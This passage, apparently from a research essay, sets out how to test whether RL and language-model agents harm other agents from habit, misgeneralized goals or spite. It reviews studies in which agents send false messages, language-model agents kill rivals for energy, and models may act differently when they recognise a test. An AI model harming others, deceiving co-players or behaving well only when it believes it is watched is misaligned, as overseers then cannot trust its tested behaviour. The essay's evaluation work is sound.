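Other researchers have moved trained agents into new settings to measure other things. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) moved agents that had evolved in a large simulated world into small "lab" worlds with many resources or few. Some agents were equally greedy in both, while others were greedier where resources were scarce. Averaging over the whole population would have hidden this difference.

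*You Only Align Once* (2026) describes a similar test for cooperation instead of harm. It placed a language model trained to cooperate in one game into another, called Sugarscape, without further training, and prompted it to exploit others. In a population of 100 such agents, 91.5 per cent of trades succeeded, compared with 21.6 per cent among agents running the unmodified model. The trained behaviour persisted in the new game, and the comparison with the unmodified model showed how much of it came from the training. A test of harm needs the same kind of comparison, with an agent that never gained anything by harming others.

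### Building the variants

Suppose a shared orchard grows ten apples every 100 steps, and two agents pick five each. Only the agent under test has a beam, and one hit removes its rival for 100 steps. During that time the agent picks all ten apples, so harming the rival gains it five extra apples.

To make a neutral variant, the experimenter builds a wall down the middle, with five apples growing on each side every 100 steps. The agent can see and fire over the wall but can't cross it. It now picks five apples whether or not it removes the rival, but a removed rival still loses five. To make a costly variant, the experimenter also takes one apple from the agent for each shot.

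| Orchard | Apples if the agent spares the rival | Apples if it removes the rival | Gain from harming | Rival's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 5 | 10 | +5 | 5 |
| Shared, 1 apple per shot | 5 | 9 | +4 | 5 |
| Private | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Private, 1 apple per shot | 5 | 4 | −1 | 5 |

As the second row shows, a charge alone doesn't make harm a net loss while the orchard is still shared. The figures are for an agent that never misses. An agent that needs three shots to hit its rival loses three apples in the last row instead of one, so the experimenter should calculate the loss from the agent's accuracy.

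Shooting must not take time away from picking either. In Gathering, an apple grows back a fixed time after an agent picks it, so an agent that stops to shoot also delays its next apple. The experimenter can avoid most of this delay by letting apples ripen on a fixed schedule and stay on the tree until an agent picks them. An agent with five apples to pick in 100 steps then has steps to spare for shooting.

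Robbery is simpler. In the paying variant, a thief moves three apples from the victim's basket to its own. In the neutral variant the three apples vanish, and in the costly variant the thief also loses one of its own. The evolving programs in the previous section already lost part of what they stole, and a neutral variant would destroy all of it. Robbery also gives quicker feedback than the orchard, because a thief that can see its own basket can notice at once that nothing has arrived, while an agent that removes a rival has to wait to find out that the apples haven't grown.

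A wall changes the payoff, but it also changes what the agent sees, keeps the rival at a distance and stops the two from bumping into each other. The experimenter could instead leave the orchard open and halt half of its growth whenever the rival is away. The payoffs would match those of the private orchard, and nothing would look different until the rival had gone. But before firing, the agent could not know that firing no longer brought it any gain. Much of the difficulty in interpreting the test comes from this trade-off between changing only the payoff and letting the agent see the change.

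### Checking that the gain is gone

Trained agents often find payoffs that a designer overlooked, so the experimenter must check the sums in the table by training two groups of fresh agents in the neutral variant, one with a working beam and one whose fire button does nothing. The frozen agent can't be used for this check because it learned in a different orchard and may not exploit a payoff that a new agent would find. If the best agents with beams collect more apples than the best agents without them, some gain from harming remains. The same comparison in the shared orchard should show a gap of about five apples. If it doesn't, the training was too short for the agents to discover the gain, and finding no gap in the private orchard is only weak evidence that the gain is gone.

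*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) made a comparison of this kind, with lying as the harm. Six agents earned rewards for entering unvisited cells of a grid, and they sent one another messages to avoid covering the same ground. Five had learned to work as a team. The sixth, trained to maximize only its own reward, learned to send false messages about where it had been. It earned 103.7 on average with its messages and 45.5 without them, while the other agents averaged 45.6 with them and 58.6 without.

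In a control, Blumenkamp and Prorok put the selfish agent alone in one half of a divided grid. Its messages could still reach the team in the other half, but it no longer competed with them for cells, so sending messages made no difference to its return. The team covered as much ground as before. However, they trained the selfish agent afresh for this control. A test of residual harm requires taking the agent that had already learned to deceive the team on the shared grid and moving it behind the barrier.

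Comparing agents with working and dead beams can't show whether shooting carries a penalty. An agent with a working beam can always leave it unused, so its best return is never lower than that of an agent with a dead beam, however large the penalty. To tell a neutral variant from one that penalizes shooting, the experimenter can train a third group with a bonus for each hit, then count only its apples, not the bonus. These agents should average five apples per 100 steps in the private orchard and four when each shot takes away an apple, provided they rarely miss.

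The check must use the same co-players that the frozen agent will meet in the test, because the gain depends on what the victims have learned. When Blumenkamp and Prorok let the team continue training alongside the liar, the team's return recovered and the liar's fell to 32.9, less than it had earned when it couldn't send messages.

The experimenter should also remove the beam only from the agent whose gain is being measured. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a twelve-agent game in which apples grow back faster when more unpicked apples are nearby. When only one agent could fire the beam, it took over a territory and collected more apples than any group of its neighbours did on average. That difference overstates the gain from harming, because the neighbours were also its victims. When no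 agent could fire, the agents harvested the apples much less sustainably, so disabling every beam changes the food supply as well as the opportunity to harm.

### Payoffs that survive

Even with private orchards, removing a rival can benefit the agent in ways that don't appear in the table. One such benefit is safety from attack, so the rival here has no beam to attack with.

Removing a rival also frees space. In another of Blumenkamp and Prorok's tasks, sixteen agents walked to assigned goals, and only one could stand on a cell at a time. In such games, removing an agent may clear the way for others. Separating agents with walls prevents this, as does letting them walk through each other.

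Hitting a rival can also give an agent information, a gain that is easier to overlook. An agent that sees only part of the grid has to keep track of a rival that might get in its way. A hit removes the rival for the next 100 steps, so the agent can stop looking for it during that time. Showing every agent the whole grid removes most of this advantage.

Some benefits of harming a rival come only later in an episode. In the game that Perolat and colleagues studied, agents learned early in training to stop firing, because apples were plentiful and firing brought no benefit. Once they could pick fast enough to exhaust the supply, they started removing one another, first when apples were very scarce and then when they were increasingly abundant. Firing amid abundance could still have benefited the agents rather than being a leftover habit, because each removal left fewer agents eating, so the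 supply recovered and the survivors had more to pick later in the episode. An experimenter should therefore measure the gain over a whole episode. The experimenter should also use frozen rivals and replace them after each episode, so that no rival learns to keep its distance.

### Actions that continue after the reward has lost its value

If the checks find no remaining gain and the frozen agent still fires, it may be firing out of habit, or it may be unable to detect the change. Animal learning researchers have a standard test for habit, called outcome devaluation.

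A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or, as *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes, by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn from new rewards during the test. If it presses less than before, it had been pressing to get the food, and researchers call its behaviour goal-directed. If it carries on, as animals with a lot of training often do, they call the pressing a habit.

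Researchers don't conclude from this that the rat wants to press the lever for its own sake. The same caution applies when an agent with millions of steps of practice keeps firing.

Animal researchers also check that the loss of value, and not something else about the procedure, caused the change. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank for 45 minutes before each test. On one day they drank the flavour they had been earning and on another day a different flavour, so that fullness alone couldn't explain a difference in pressing. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned. *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* gave rats a choice between two levers, one for each of two foods, after they had eaten their fill of one food. It summarised their choices in an index:

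(presses for the valued food − presses for the devalued food) / (all presses)

The orchard can offer a similar choice. The agent meets two rivals, one that shares its orchard and one behind a wall, and the experimenter compares how often the agent fires at each. If it fires 30 times at the first and 10 times at the second, the index is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or 0.5. An agent that fires only for apples, and knows which rival competes for them, scores 1. An agent that fires equally at both scores 0, but the reason could be habit, spite or a failure to understand the wall.

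The wall changes what a shot leads to, whereas feeding a rat changes what the food is worth to it, so only the feeding is strictly a devaluation. *Navigation through the complex world* counts sensitivity to either kind of change as a sign of goal-directed behaviour. To devalue the apples, the experimenter could train the agent with a gauge on its screen that shows how many points an apple is worth in the current episode, then make apples worth zero in the test. If the agent stops picking apples but keeps shooting, it has evidently read the gauge and isn't shooting to get apples. Its habit of shooting could still be stronger than its habit of picking. Unlike a wall, the gauge leaves the orchard and the rival looking exactly as they did in training.

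### Why a frozen agent may be unable to stop

Whether an agent can adjust when the gain is removed depends on how it chooses actions. The agents in Gathering rate actions by past rewards, without predicting what will happen if they fire. Researchers call this model-free learning. Leibo and colleagues note that it is a leading candidate theory of how animals form habits, so they say their results cover only behaviour that arises "by habit" rather than through conscious deliberation.

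For an agent of this kind, a hidden change of payoff can't reveal a motive. If its ratings are frozen and the screen looks the same, it will choose the same actions with the same probabilities, whatever happens to the apples afterwards. In the orchard with the hidden change, even a wholly selfish agent would keep firing as it did in training until something looked different. The experimenter would record a lot of residual harm, but it wouldn't be evidence of spite.

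An agent that plans by predicting what each action leads to could respond sooner. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a kind of learner that falls between the two. It stores predictions of which situations will follow its current one, and combines them with the current value of each. Such an agent could stop firing when the gauge showed that apples were worthless. But it would probably need new experience to respond to the wall, because it would still be using stored predictions that extra apples follow a hit.

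The link between habits and model-free learning is disputed. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) cites more recent accounts in which habits grow through repetition. On those accounts, an agent's habit of firing depends more on how often it has fired than on how many apples it earned by firing. An experimenter who wants to reduce habit should therefore try shortening the training as well as reducing the gain.

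People can adjust as soon as an experimenter tells them what has changed, unlike a network that only receives pictures of an orchard. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, which reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people, participants learned responses that prevented electric shocks to their wrists. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants that it would receive no more shocks.

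### Goals that outlive their purpose

An agent can also keep up its trained behavior in a way too flexible to call a habit. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that keep their skills in a new environment but pursue a goal other than the one their training rewarded. Their best-known example is the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, the coin had always been beside the end wall, so the agent might have learned to seek the wall. To test this, they made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests it had learned to go right.

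Another of their experiments, Keys and Chests, is closer to the question about harm. An agent in a maze collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. It had learned to collect keys as a means of getting rewards, and it kept collecting them when extra keys no longer brought any.

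Removing rivals could work the same way. In a shared orchard, a missing rival always leaves more apples for the agent, so training may produce an agent that aims to have rivals gone. In a private orchard, that agent would chase and shoot rivals as skilfully as before, even though it gained nothing. This would meet Taylor's definition of a preference if it held across many contexts, but it wouldn't be spite unless the agent also aimed at the rival's loss. The agent might be just as satisfied if the rival left with plenty of apples.

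Before concluding that an agent has such a goal, the experimenter has to show that the new environment hasn't just confused it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this by scoring agents on the goal they seemed to be pursuing, which was not part of their training rewards. In the orchard, that score could be the number of steps the rival spends off the grid. An agent that keeps its rival away most of the time is still competent. If an agent gets stuck against the wall and fires at random, it may fire as many shots, but they show only that the wall has disrupted its behaviour.

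### Separating the explanations

The explanations predict different results when the experimenter changes the beam, the orchard or the means of harming.

| Explanation | The agent knows its beam is a dud | The agent knows that removal brings no apples | A new way to remove the rival | A way to destroy the rival's apples without removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of firing | Keeps firing | Keeps firing | Ignores it | Ignores it |
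| Seeking apples, unaware of the change | Stops | Stops | Uses it if removal seems to pay | Ignores it |
| Goal of removing rivals | Stops | Keeps firing | Uses it | Ignores it |
| Spite | Stops | Keeps firing | Uses it | Uses it |

The table assumes that the agent can recognise each change and understands each new device. Both are hard to arrange with a frozen policy.

A visible sign that the gain is gone helps only if the agent has learned what the sign means. The experimenter could use red soil for all the games in which removing the rival brings extra apples, and blue soil for separate lessons in which it brings none. In the lessons the agent can't fire, and a trapdoor sometimes takes the rival away. *Predictive representations* describes an experiment with a similar order, in which people went through a learning phase, a relearning phase and then a test. An agent that has learned the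 signs will look for extra apples after the rival disappears on red soil but not on blue. If it fires on blue soil during the test, the experimenter can largely rule out that it failed to notice the change. If it doesn't fire, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent has never fired on blue soil and may hold back for that reason alone.

It would be simpler to include some costly games, with a working beam, in the main training, but even a few could train away the behaviour that the experimenter wants to measure. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the tendency to run past it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. Training separate agents with costly games as 0, 2 and 10 per cent of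 the total would show how quickly the behaviour fades as that share rises.

An agent can sometimes adapt during play even when its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are frozen. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) found that agents trained against many different co-players learned to work out a good response during play. An agent like this could play several rounds in the private orchard and find out that removing the rival frees no apples. If it fires less in each round, it was probably firing to get apples. If it keeps firing, it is less likely to be doing so because it doesn't know that firing gains it nothing. The rival should behave the same way in every round, because otherwise the agent may be adapting to the rival instead of the payoff. An agent that remembers nothing between steps can't learn from these rounds.

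A memoryless agent would have to keep learning to get used to the new orchard. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels without any information about reward there and, unlike the ordinary agent, came to pursue the coin. Learning without reward information therefore avoids rewarding or penalising shots, but it can still change the goal being tested.

**Sham harm.** As explained earlier, a dud beam shows whether the agent fires for the sake of the damage. But a real hit removes the rival for 100 steps, whereas a sham hit leaves it in place, so the agent can fire again straight away. A raw count of shots will therefore overstate the agent's tendency to fire the dud. The experimenter should divide the number of shots by the time the rival spends in view, much as Leibo and colleagues did.

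**Lifeless targets.** Each agent in Gathering sees its opponent as a red square. If it also fires at a red post that the beam can knock down, it may be responding to the colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour can matter more than shape to a trained agent. A post that stands still is easier to hit than an opponent, so the post should move along a path recorded from a real opponent. The experimenter also has to check where each shot goes, since some agents, like Fanti's, fire mostly at nothing.

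Melting Pot, a collection of test scenarios for trained agents, already includes some of what this test needs. In one scenario in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), eight agents that claim territory for reward are joined by a visitor that does nothing. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes one of its tests as one that "exposes overly aggressive policies". The collection also includes bots that often attack other players. Their own reward never included a bonus for attacking, but they became aggressive by training alongside agents that did receive one. These bots probably gained territory or protection by fighting. Placing them beside an idle visitor whose removal would gain them neither would be a convenient first trial of the whole design.

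**New ways of harming.** An agent that only has a habit of firing its beam has no reason to use a switch that dries up the rival's trees. Pressing the switch would also deprive the rival of apples without removing it, which separates spite from a goal of having rivals gone. But a frozen agent has never seen the switch, so before the test it would have to learn, in an orchard without rivals, that the switch stops apples growing on the far side. Even then, an agent that can't plan may fail to apply that lesson when a rival is present. Pressing the switch more often when a rival is on the far side than when that side is empty would therefore be good evidence of an aim, but ignoring the switch would be very little evidence against one.

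**A different history.** None of these controls shows whether the agent still harms others because harming brought it a gain in training. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, discuss a similar problem with claims that AI agents have become helpless or addicted. They recommend comparing the agent with an identical copy that didn't go through the experience in question. That comparison alone doesn't show which part of the experience mattered, so they suggest a stricter one for studies of helplessness. The control copy takes the same actions and receives the same rewards as the original, and differs only in that its rewards depend on its actions.

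In the orchard the roles are reversed, because the original's actions bring the rewards. The control copy would fire whenever the original did and receive the same apples at the same moments, whether or not its own shots hit. If both copies fire equally often in the private orchard, repetition or a chance link between shots and apples is enough to explain the firing. If only the original fires there, its firing depends on having learned that shots bring apples, though the firing may still have become a habit.

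After the frozen test, the experimenter can let the agent learn again and measure how fast the harm fades. Some animal studies also add a stage with rewards. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats first pressed a lever that gave no food and later pressed it when it gave food again.

The agent should resume learning in the costly variant, where every shot loses it an apple, because rewards in the neutral variant put no steady pressure on it to stop firing. To show whether it stops unusually slowly, the test needs a second behavior for comparison. For example, during the original training, the agent could also learn to ring a bell that releases an apple, until it rings as often as it fires. In the test, ringing the bell would also lose it an apple. If firing and ringing fade at the same speed, habit is enough to explain the firing. If firing fades more slowly,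 the agent may have an aim in firing that it lacks in ringing, but it may also have learned to fire in a wider range of situations and need longer to unlearn it in each.

If the firing fades quickly, that doesn't rule out spite either. Training rewards the agent only for its own apples, so it will tend to remove any behaviour that loses the agent apples, even if that behaviour began as an attempt to hurt the rival. The time this takes shows how entrenched the firing was, and evidence about motive has to come from the tests with learning turned off.

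## Language-model agents given the chance to attack or rob

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has to discover by trial and error that harming others no longer brings a reward, and it may never do so. In a language-model agent, a large language model reads a description of a situation and writes what to do, so an experimenter can state the rewards in a sentence, check that the model has understood them and ask for its reasons. But the description may also suggest a role to play. The training data contains many stories like that of a starving agent with a weapon, so a model given this situation may continue the story instead of weighing the rewards.

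### Killing another agent for its energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and an agent that runs out dies. Food restores 50 units. The instructions set no goal but list the possible actions, which include sharing energy and choosing to "attack and kill other agents" nearby to get their energy.

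In one test, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each, and there is no food. Masumori and Ikegami ran it with the standard instructions and again with one added sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the share of trials with an attack or a gift of energy.

| Model | Attacked, standard | Attacked, "game" | Shared, standard | Shared, "game" |
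|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, and the averages and standard deviations they report for sharing fit six trials per model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the standard prompt and in one of six with the added sentence. If the sentence made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about 8 per cent of the time. The attack rates of zero are no more reliable, because a model that attacked in 30 per cent of trials would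 make no attacks in six trials about 12 per cent of the time.

Each percentage is also the share of trials with at least one attack, not the share of opportunities that an agent took. An agent with 20 units can move ten times, so two agents that keep moving have about 20 opportunities to attack between them. If GPT-4o had taken only 9 per cent of those opportunities, more than 80 per cent of trials would have contained an attack.

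Agents in this test gain energy by attacking others. The rules list no energy penalty for attacking, and the reply form asks for a move and, separately, an optional attack, so attacking doesn't use up a turn either. A successful attack gives the attacker whatever energy the victim has left, up to 20 units, which is enough for ten more moves. The grid holds no food, so the killer still dies later, but agents see only the cells around them and can't rule out finding some. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have "genuine survival instincts". The attacks are consistent with that, but also with a model that treats energy as its score, or one that writes what a desperate character would do. They can't count as evidence of spite, because every attack came with a reward.

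### Why plentiful food doesn't remove the gain

Masumori and Ikegami also ran a larger world with food, up to 60 agents and 1,000 time steps. In it, GPT-4o shared energy often and attacked "occasionally". Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked, while GPT-4.1 mini mostly tried to reproduce. Masumori and Ikegami give no attack rate for these runs that can be compared with the 83.3 per cent, so a test with plenty of food is still missing as a comparison.

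Killing still brings a gain when food is plentiful, so even with an attack rate, the comparison would lack a neutral variant. The killer takes the victim's energy, and in a rich world the victim has more of it. One sample agent held 343 units, about 17 times as much as an agent at the start of the starvation test. A well-fed agent needs extra energy less urgently, but it can spend 150 units on producing offspring. Agents can reproduce only while there are fewer than 60 of them, so in a full world a killing also frees a place. A drop in attacks when food was plentiful would suggest that need drives them, but continued attacks would not show that agents attack without anything to gain.

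A neutral version of the starvation test needs a much smaller change. The two agents would still have 20 units of energy each and no food, but the instructions would say that a dead agent's energy disappears. In a version where attacking leaves the attacker worse off, each attack would also use 1 unit of the attacker's energy. The second agent would have to be unable to attack, because both agents could attack in the original test, and one justified its attack partly by saying that the other had "already attacked me".

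### Believed gain and actual gain

Removing the gain from harming others in a simulation's rules isn't enough if the agent still believes there is one. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which simulates moral evolution, gives an example. GPT-5-mini controlled a band of eight hunter-gatherers who could gather plants, hunt, have children, rob and fight. The instructions assigned each one a moral type: two were selfish, two cared only about their families, two cared about anyone who would care about them in return, and two cared about everyone.

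An attacker loses 1 health point for each robbery or fight. According to the instructions, a successful robbery moves 3 points from the victim to the robber (half the robber's physical ability, which was 6 for everyone), while a successful fight destroys 6 of the victim's points and gives the attacker nothing. If only health points mattered, fighting would harm the victim and leave the attacker worse off.

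In one run with scarce food, a selfish agent attacked the other selfish agent without provocation at step 2 and kept attacking until step 9. The victim never fought back and spent its turns proposing joint hunts. The attacker could have robbed the victim instead. By attacking, it gave up 3 points per successful attack to destroy 3 more, which implies a weight s above 1 in the spite formula. Taken at face value, this means the agent cared more about the victim's losses than about its own gains.

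The agent's written reasoning suggests that it expected to gain from harming the victim, which it described as a competitor for its "reproductive niche" that it had to eliminate first. An agent that believes a rival's death will leave it more food, or more room for its children, is harming for what it sees as gain, regardless of how the rules assign health points.

It is unclear whether the attacker gained from the attack. Other agents killed the victim at step 10 and the attacker at step 15, and neither left any offspring. But the attacker might have died early even if it hadn't attacked, because another agent had proposed at step 1 that the group eliminate both selfish agents. To measure the gain, an experimenter would have to restart the run many times from step 2, with and without the option to fight, and compare how long the attacker lived and how many children it had.

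Its belief also had some basis. Food was scarce, and the instructions told every agent that its "ultimate success metric" was how popular its family gene was at the end. If "popular" means the family's share of the population, every death outside the family raises that share. A neutral variant for a language model therefore has to rule out such inferences explicitly, by stating that the other player's fate won't change the food supply and that nobody will compare the players' results.

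The episode comes from one of the four runs that Zhou and colleagues made with scarce food, and they call killings between agents rare. It is also better evidence of how GPT-5-mini plays a selfish character than of how it behaves without one. The selfish agents' instructions described them as willing to "lie, steal, manipulate, or fight if necessary" for resources. Zhou and colleagues stress that no instruction told selfish agents to attack each other, and they describe the aggression as entirely emergent. That is accurate in a narrow sense, but the role had already given the agents a reason to fight, which was to get resources, and named fighting as a way to do it.

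### Misread penalties

An agent may also misunderstand the numbers. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with penalties instead of rewards. If both players choose A, each gets a penalty of 6. If both choose B, each gets 2. If they choose differently, the player who chose A gets no penalty and the other gets 10. Whatever the other player chooses, choosing A reduces a player's own penalty and increases the other's, so the player gains by harming the other.

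The researchers multiplied all the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10 and ran the game in English and Vietnamese. At the smallest scale, Claude 3.5 Haiku leaned towards A. Huynh and colleagues suggest that in Vietnamese it misjudged the size of the numbers and maximised its penalties instead of minimising them.

That explanation works only if the model saw a faulty version of the game. With correctly scaled penalties, a player who wants a small penalty chooses A, so leaning towards A is ordinary self-interest, and a player who mistook penalties for rewards would choose B. But two cells are swapped in the small-penalty table that Huynh and colleagues print, so a player who chooses A against B gets the large penalty and the player who chose B gets none.

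| Small-penalty game | Player who wants a small penalty | Player who takes penalties for rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled correctly | Chooses A | Chooses B |
| As printed | Chooses B | Chooses A |

If the swap is only a misprint, the model may have understood the game. If the model received the swapped numbers, it was choosing the larger penalty, but the table may be partly why. The choices alone can't show which happened. A question such as "How large is your penalty if you choose A and the other player chooses B?" could have settled this, because the answer would show both which numbers the model had been given and how it read them.

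Mistakes of this kind could easily look like spite. If an agent loses 1 point for each attack but misreads the loss as a bonus, it will attack to gain points, and the experimenter will record that it gave up points to do harm. The comprehension question should therefore ask for a calculation ("How many points will each of you have after each choice?"), since a model can answer yes to "Do you understand?" even when it has misunderstood the rules. Stating final balances instead of penalties and deductions would also leave less to misread.

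### Paying to lower another player's score

Few experiments have let language models harm others at a loss to themselves, and none seems to have combined all the controls from the experiments with people. *neuralFOMO* (2025), which measured envy-like preferences in eight models, comes closest. In a point-allocation game, Qwen-3-30B gave up four of its own points to lower its opponent's score. *neuralFOMO* attributes the exchange to spite, but also says that the model put its relative position ahead of its own total. That second explanation is concern for relative payoff, which leads to the same choices as spite when there are only two players. The exchange is a single example, so it shows that the model can make such a choice but not how often it does.

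The eight models differed, so an average over all of them would hide how individual models behaved. When the gap between the players' payoffs stayed constant, Llama-4-Maverick showed the most envious profile, scoring high on both self-interest and reducing the other player's payoff. Another model reliably picked the option it justified as fair and mutually beneficial.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026), models of several sizes could pay to punish one another after contributing to a common fund. At some sizes, the agents that had contributed most received the most punishment. This looks nasty, since discouraging contributors would shrink the fund for everybody. People sometimes do the same, often because free riders retaliate against the cooperators who punished them. At every model size, the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one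 round and the punishment it dealt in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12, so the models apparently were not retaliating.

Because retaliation is unlikely, spite is more worth considering as an explanation, but the pattern was too unstable to support it. By Taylor's definition, a preference has to appear across a wide range of contexts. This pattern changed direction between model sizes and shifted substantially when the experimenters reworded the instructions. Careless choices, or a misunderstanding of whom the punishment would hit, could also explain it.

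Inequality aversion is a serious rival to spite as an explanation for language models' behaviour. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025), from the Federal Reserve and Stanford, gave models sums of money to divide and found that most favoured equal splits. They estimated that the models showed stronger inequality aversion than people typically do. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How does AI distribute the pie?*, which summarises a 2026 study of the ultimatum game, reports that some models reject low offers, as people do. In both cases, either inequality aversion or retaliation could explain the refusals. A model that starts a money-burning game with less than its victim will therefore probably burn some of the victim's money even without spite.

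Reasoning may have the opposite effect. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and did less to enforce norms. Punishing usually lowers the punisher's own payoff, so a reasoning model may do little harm of this kind because it has calculated the loss. It might still harm others freely when its own payoff is unaffected, so a test in which harming always lowers the agent's payoff could miss much of the harm it would do.

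### Wording, assigned roles and recognised tests

One added sentence appeared to prevent most of GPT-4o's attacks in the starvation test. With the same sentence added, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from attacking in half of the trials to attacking in none, and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't change. In their discussion, Masumori and Ikegami describe Flash as peaceful only without the sentence, the reverse of their figures. They suggest that GPT-4o attacked out of a real survival instinct, because it attacked less when it had reason to think the danger was only a game.

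The sentence changes several things at once. It gives the agent the role of a player. It makes death less serious, and so the victim's energy less valuable. It may also lead the model to infer that somebody has set up the situation and is watching. An experimenter could separate these effects by changing one thing at a time, for example by mentioning a simulation but not a player, or by stating that researchers will read the choices. With six trials per version, only very large differences would be detectable.

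In preliminary runs, Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" and saw comparable behaviour, though they report no rates. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* found more sensitivity to wording when it called the same sanction a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment. The Rennes experiments found that wording matters for people too, but a language model has only the wording to go on. Because of safety training, a model may also avoid an option called "kill" but readily choose the same option when it is called "option 2".

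An assigned personality can almost entirely determine how an agent behaves. In a game about contributing to a common fund, Huynh and colleagues gave some agents a selfish personality. GPT-4o then never contributed, while Mistral Large contributed about 1 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 2 per cent. The format in which an agent must answer can also suggest a personality. In the hunter-gatherer simulation, every agent had to keep a record with a section for retaliation plans, and the suggested aims included "fight him to death". Having to fill in that section may lead an agent to look for someone to retaliate against.

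Stating a goal causes a similar problem. The prompt for a punishment game in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) gives the model the "sole objective" of maximising its own score over ten rounds. A model that follows this instruction should never give up part of its score to punish in the last round, when punishment can no longer change anyone's behaviour. A model that doesn't punish then may only be following the instruction, while one that does has disobeyed, miscalculated, or acted on something besides the score. Masumori and Ikegami avoid this problem by setting no goal, but their instructions then give the model no reason to value energy, so losing 1 unit might not deter it. Running a test with and without a stated goal would show how much of the restraint comes from the instruction.

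Models may also recognise a test. Money-burning games appear in published papers, and a model trained on those papers could infer what the experimenter is looking for. Cook and colleagues found that hiding the social context of an allocation task shifted the models' choices, so even revealing that another party is involved can affect the results. To check for recognition, an experimenter can show the instructions to separate copies of the model and ask what the text is for. If the model harms others less in the versions that its copies usually identify as tests, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Frequent harm in an obvious test is also hard to interpret, because the model may be acting out a harmful role that the scenario seems to call for.

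### What stated reasons can show

Many of these agents explained their actions. One agent that attacked in the starvation test wrote that taking the other's energy "may be the only way to survive", and sent its victim an apology. Qwen-3-30B wrote about its relative position, and the selfish hunter-gatherer wrote about competition. None of them mentioned wanting the other to suffer, but that doesn't rule out spite.

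A model's explanation of its action is also text it generated, shaped by the same prompt. Masumori and Ikegami asked their agents to describe their "thoughts and feelings" before choosing an action, which invites a dramatic answer. Zhou and colleagues told theirs to think according to their assigned moral type and to be faithful to their character. An agent assigned a selfish character will give selfish reasons, whether or not those reasons influenced what it did.

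Even a sincere explanation can be hard to use. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, studied language models in the ultimatum game and found that some offered the other player a very large share. An observer would call this generous, but the models reasoned about the risk that the other player would refuse. As Araujo and Uhlig say, this reasoning is puzzling to a human observer. The models often offered more than they needed to for the other player to accept, so neither the choice nor the explanation makes sense by itself.

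An agent's explanations for its attacks are most useful for suggesting what to change in the next version of the experiment. If the agent says it attacked for energy, the experimenter can make the victim's energy vanish instead of going to the attacker, and see whether the attacks stop. If it says the victim was a competitor, the experimenter can tell it that the two will never compete for anything. An explanation deserves some trust if it correctly predicts what happens in the changed version. If the agent attacks just as often and gives a new reason each time, the experimenter has reason to distrust all of its explanations.

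They can also expose false beliefs. The agent that said it had "already" suffered an attack was still alive, although the instructions describe attacks as fatal. Either attacks didn't always kill, or the agent was wrong about what had happened. Either way, it based its decision on something that isn't in the written rules.

Asking an agent for its reasons may change its choice, as the comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models suggests, so the experimenter should ask for reasons in only some of the trials.

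### A test with stated payoffs

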